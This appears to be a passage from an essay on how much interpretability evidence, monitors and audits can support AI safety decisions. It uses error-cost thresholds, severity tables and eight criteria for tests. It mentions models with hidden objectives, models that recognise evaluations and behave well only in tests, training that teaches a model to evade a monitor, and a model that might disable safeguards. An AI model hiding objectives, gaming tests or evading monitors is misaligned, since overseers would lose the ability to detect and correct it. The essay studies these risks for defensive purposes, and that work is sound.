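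A monitor's error rate can also change because people respond to the monitor. Attackers look for wording that it misses, and developers who train a model to avoid being flagged may teach the model to produce the same behaviour with different activations. Researchers then have to measure the error rate again. An explanation of why the monitor works could help them predict which changes will break it, but wouldn't replace the new measurement.

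### Does the mechanism have to be real?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer networks. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had switched to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress on tasks with a clear outcome. It had concluded that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, those of large models acting as agents in complicated environments.

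Its own results with SAEs had contributed to the change. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Many people had hoped that SAE features would generalise better than ordinary probes, because a feature that corresponds to a real concept should work wherever the concept occurs. The researchers therefore tested both on kinds of prompt missing from the training data.

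Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the new ones. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also generalised worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

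This was a severe test of the claim that SAE features make better monitors, because a real advantage would probably have shown up on unfamiliar prompts. It did not test whether any particular feature is real. A nearly perfect score also does not show that the probe detects intent, because the harmful prompts might have differed from the harmless ones in a simpler way, such as vocabulary.

Méloux and colleagues defend, on philosophical grounds, the pragmatic view that an explanation is a useful model of the network and should be judged by whether it helps people predict and control what the network does. They reject the search for the one true algorithm, but they still want demanding tests. They ask researchers to compare each explanation with serious alternatives and report their uncertainty, and they call beating a random network "a very low bar". They add that false discoveries become more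 likely as researchers consider more possible explanations.

Others think the pragmatists are giving up too early. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability had a real chance of success if it matured in time to matter. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. Lindsey's update, published a month before 2027, suggests that Anthropic is still far from that goal.

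*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the most optimistic recent case. Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which had led researchers to turn to SAEs. An older design had made the last layer of a well-known image network unreadable. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

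If he is right, researchers can study a network's own parts instead of a second model's approximation of them, which would remove one source of error. But he calls the idea a working hypothesis and the language-model figures preliminary, and those figures depend on what counts as one job. Even a convincing description of when a neuron is active doesn't establish what later layers do with that activity. Heap and colleagues got high scores for descriptions of directions in random networks, so an audit like this needs random networks as a control.

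The pragmatists have the better argument about monitors. A company that wants to catch cyber-attacks should use whatever catches most of them, and DeepMind's experiment shows that the more interpretable method can be worse. Pragmatism is less useful for claims about untested situations, because success on past tasks is evidence about the future only if the same mechanism will still be at work. In the invented XOR network, for example, knowing about one pair of neurons was enough to predict every answer but not to stop the calculation.

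### What a mistake costs

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that no amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require much more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

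Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. An interpretability team could work this way, telling the company that there is a 3% chance the model has a hidden objective and leaving the release decision to its executives. Rudner had anticipated this objection. To report 3%, he would say, the team has to accept the claim that the probability is 3%, and that claim could be wrong too.

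Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in different years disagreed about which contained tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous makes a false alarm more likely, while calling it harmless makes a missed danger more likely. Researchers therefore make choices that affect safety before anybody calculates a probability. An auditor makes the same kind of choice when she decides whether an ambiguous description of a model's activations is evidence of deception.

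The cost of errors can be turned into a threshold. Suppose a company wants to rely on the claim that its model has no hidden objective. If the claim is false, relying on it costs 1,000 units. If the claim is true, waiting for more evidence costs 1 unit. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false:

- Relying on the claim has an expected cost of 1,000*p*.
- Waiting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*.

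Relying on it has the lower expected loss only if 1,000*p* < 1 − *p*, so *p* must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the ratio of the losses were 10 to 1, the company could accept a 9% chance of being wrong.

Nobody can measure precisely how many times worse a mistaken release is than a needless delay. The company is badly placed to choose this ratio alone, because it gains from an early release while other people bear much of the harm. The calculation still shows what a decision assumes. An executive who relies on a claim with a 5% chance of being false is implicitly treating a mistaken release as less than 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

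Other safeguards change the threshold. If they would prevent 90% of the harm from a hidden objective, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 100 and the company can accept a chance of about 1%. So a tool can be worth running even if it isn't reliable enough to be the main defence. But the calculation assumes that the safeguards still work when the claim is false, and a model with a hidden objective might try to disable them.

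The harm from an error also depends on how the evidence is used. If a reading of the activations wrongly suggests that a model has recognised a test, researchers lose some time checking. If they wrongly take the absence of such readings as proof that the model's good behaviour is genuine, they could deploy a dangerous model. A tool can therefore be reliable enough to prompt further checks but not nearly reliable enough to justify deployment.

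### Why severity is not the chance of being wrong

A threshold of 1 in 1,000 limits the chance that the claim is false given the test result. That chance depends on both the test's severity and how probable the claim was before the test, as it did for the 1,000 proposed mechanisms. A severity of 0.999 therefore does not guarantee that the threshold is met.

The table shows how severe a test must be to bring the chance of error down to 1 in 1,001, assuming that true claims always pass. The last column applies to searches for something hidden. It gives the number of planted cases a search must find, without missing any, to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is low enough.

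| Chance that the claim was false before the test | Highest acceptable miss rate | Severity needed | Planted cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.991 | 332 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 90% | 0.011% | 0.9999 | About 27,000 |

The requirements get stricter if true claims sometimes fail the test. If half of true claims failed, the acceptable miss rates would be halved. By comparison, Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit on three saboteurs, and *AuditBench* contains 14 behaviours.

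Nobody knows which row applies to a model that may have hidden objectives, but researchers can work backwards and report what a decision would have to assume. A test with a severity of 0.95 is enough for a threshold of 1 in 1,001 only if the chance that the claim was false was below about 2% before the test. Readers who think 2% is too optimistic will then know that the test isn't enough to support the decision.

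Mayo is right to separate how well tested a claim is from how probable it is, but a safety decision needs both. A company can reach any threshold of confidence without running a test if it assumes that hidden objectives are rare enough. Severity shows how much of its confidence comes from testing rather than from that assumption.

Combining several tests can reduce the chance of error faster than improving one of them, if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three behavioural tests each miss 10% of hidden objectives. If the misses are independent, together the tests miss one in 1,000. But if 5% of hidden objectives belong to models that recognise every behavioural test and behave well in it, adding more such tests can't bring the combined miss rate below 5%. Anthropic acknowledges a risk of this kind among the limitations of its argument, noting that models may recognise evaluations more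 often than it believes.

Evidence about internals is most valuable here. A search of the activations that found just 40% of the models that recognise every test would lower the 5% floor to 3%. The search would be far too unreliable to use alone, but no further behavioural test could do the same. To claim this benefit, researchers need to show that the search works on models that behave well in tests, not only on models that conversation would have exposed.

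### Eight criteria

Researchers have overturned or revised some claims about features, interventions and circuits. Those claims failed in a limited number of ways, and each criterion in the table guards against one of those ways. The last column gives the least demanding use for which researchers should require the criterion.

| Criterion | Failure it guards against | Required for |
|---|---|---|
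| A precise claim that states the component, the inputs and the expected effect | Almost any result would have fitted the claim | Exploration |
| A named rival explanation | The evidence fits another account equally well | Supporting argument |
| A null control | The method finds the structure where it doesn't exist | Supporting argument |
| A positive control | The method finds nothing because it can't detect the structure | Supporting argument |
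| Fresh data | Researchers fitted the claim to the examples they tested it on | Supporting argument |
| An intervention on which the rivals disagree | The intervention works, but every rival predicted that it would | Supporting argument, if the claim is about a mechanism |
| Stability under analysts' choices | The result depends on one setting, prompt template or replacement value | Sole reliance |
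| A match to deployment | The result holds for the test model or prompts but not for the product | Sole reliance |

When a researcher is exploring for ideas, a wrong one wastes a few days. A precise claim is enough at this stage, because she and everyone else can see what would count against it. Demanding all eight criteria would mostly stop people from finding anything. She may still want a run on a random network, since it takes so little effort.

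A supporting argument is one of several reasons for a decision, as the alignment assessment is in Anthropic's risk report. It adds to the other reasons only if the test behind it could have come out differently. A claim that something is present depends mainly on the null control, and a claim that something is absent depends mainly on the positive control. Stability and a match to deployment would strengthen the argument, but a company can use it without them if the company says they are missing and gives the argument less weight.

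A safety decision should rest on a test alone only if the test meets all eight criteria and the estimated chance that the claim is false is below a threshold set by how much harm an error would do. Published searches for hidden objectives fall far short of this standard. They have dozens of positive controls at most, rather than the hundreds or thousands required in the table of severities, and nearly all the controls are planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

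Monitors are exempt from some of these requirements. A company can rely on a monitor without naming a rival explanation of how it works or intervening on the network, because the claim is only about error rates. But the standards for fresh data and for matching deployment are much higher. The company needs recent examples of real traffic, attempts by skilled people to evade the monitor, and a new measurement of the error rates whenever the model changes.

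For example, the natural-language descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations were taken as evidence that the model treated certain situations as tests without saying so. A rival explanation is that the tool's first copy detected signs of an artificial scenario in the activations and wrote "test", though nothing in the audited model used that information. If researchers remove the signal, the model's behaviour may change under the first explanation but shouldn't under the second. Agreement between several methods that only read the activations would not distinguish the two, since all the methods could pick up the same unused information. Altered prompts are better, provided the alterations change how test-like the scenario looks and little else.

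### Who checks, and the trouble with checklists

Readers of a release assessment can seldom rerun the experiments behind it, especially if the developer hasn't released the model, so somebody has to audit those experiments. Lan and colleagues want researchers to draw auditing guidelines from discussions on their proposed review platform. Their examples overlap with the criteria above. They ask auditors to check for tests on null baselines, on random rather than favourable samples, and on inputs altered to break the explanation.

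Lan and colleagues also give guidelines for particular methods. An SAE direction that seems to represent a concept may fail to activate on some examples of it because a more specific direction activates instead. They therefore want researchers to measure how many examples the direction misses, as well as how often it is right when active. The miss rate is the figure that matters most to anyone using a "deception" direction as a monitor.

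Interpretability could copy standards from other fields. Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes at once follow MIAME, which specifies what they must report so that others can interpret and repeat the experiment. Medical researchers use GRADE to rate how certain a body of evidence is. The difference matters for interpretability because an experiment can meet a reporting standard perfectly and still be a bad test. Under GRADE, reviewers judge the evidence itself and lower their rating if, for example, the patients in the studies differ from the patients the decision concerns. Evidence from planted objectives would get a lower rating for the same reason when used to support claims about natural ones.

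Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements and to change as the field learns, and they say nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Barez and colleagues likewise list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks interpretability creates.

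The warning applies to the eight criteria too. A team could satisfy all of them and test almost nothing, by naming a rival that nobody believes, choosing a null control that its method is certain to pass, and drawing "fresh" sentences from the templates it used before. Even McCann, who tried to be strict and reported the problem openly, set some thresholds that the description was guaranteed to meet. Counting how many criteria a claim satisfies makes the problem worse, because a claim that satisfies seven may be false for the reason the eighth would have exposed.

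An auditor can avoid treating the tests as a checklist by asking the team what result each one would have given, and how likely that result was, if the claim were false in the way the test is meant to detect. If the team can't answer, the test shouldn't count. The auditor should also choose some of the tests herself after the team has committed to its claim, and she should be free to report that the claim failed. The company that pays her has an interest in the outcome, so readers of the audit need to know who chose the tests and whether she could publish the results without the company's permission.

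For safety decisions, the most useful part of the proposal may be tracking what each claim depends on. A release assessment might rely on a probe, the probe on a dataset of deceptive answers, and the dataset on an assumption about what deception looks like. If another team later finds that the probe responds to a quirk of the dataset, the developer should be able to find every decision that relied on the probe. Developers could start recording these dependencies in their release assessments now, and state in advance which findings would make them reopen a decision.
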